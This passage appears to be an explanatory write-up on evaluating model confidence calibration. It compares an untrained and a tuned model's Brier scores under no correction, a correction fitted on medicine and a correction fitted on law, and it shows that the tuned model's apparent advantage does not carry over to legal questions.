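The tuned model is better on both fixed sets, so it hasn't only learned to spot the untrained model's mistakes. The gap is largest on each model's own answers, but 0.030 of it comes from the uncertainty term, which falls from 0.240 to 0.210 as accuracy rises. Someone who reported only this row would attribute that 0.030 to better confidence estimates instead of more accurate answers.

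Finally, the team tests both models on 2,000 answers to legal questions, a domain that neither the training nor the calibration data covered. Half of the answers are right. For both models, the high-confidence half is right 60% of the time and the low-confidence half 40%.

| Correction | Untrained Brier | Tuned Brier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.381 | 0.306 | 0.075 |
| Fitted on medicine | 0.246 | 0.285 | −0.039 |
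| Fitted on law | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |

Judged by raw scores, the benefit of training seems to carry over to law. With corrections fitted on medicine, however, the tuned model does worse on law than the untrained one. In medicine, the answers to which the tuned model gave its top confidence were right 90% of the time, so the medical correction lowers that confidence only to 0.90. The same correction lowers the untrained model's top confidence to 0.70. With corrections fitted on law, the models do equally well, and both have an AUROC of 0.60. The team has good reason to use the tuned model for medical questions, but for legal ones it would do better to keep the untrained model with its medical correction and collect some graded legal answers.
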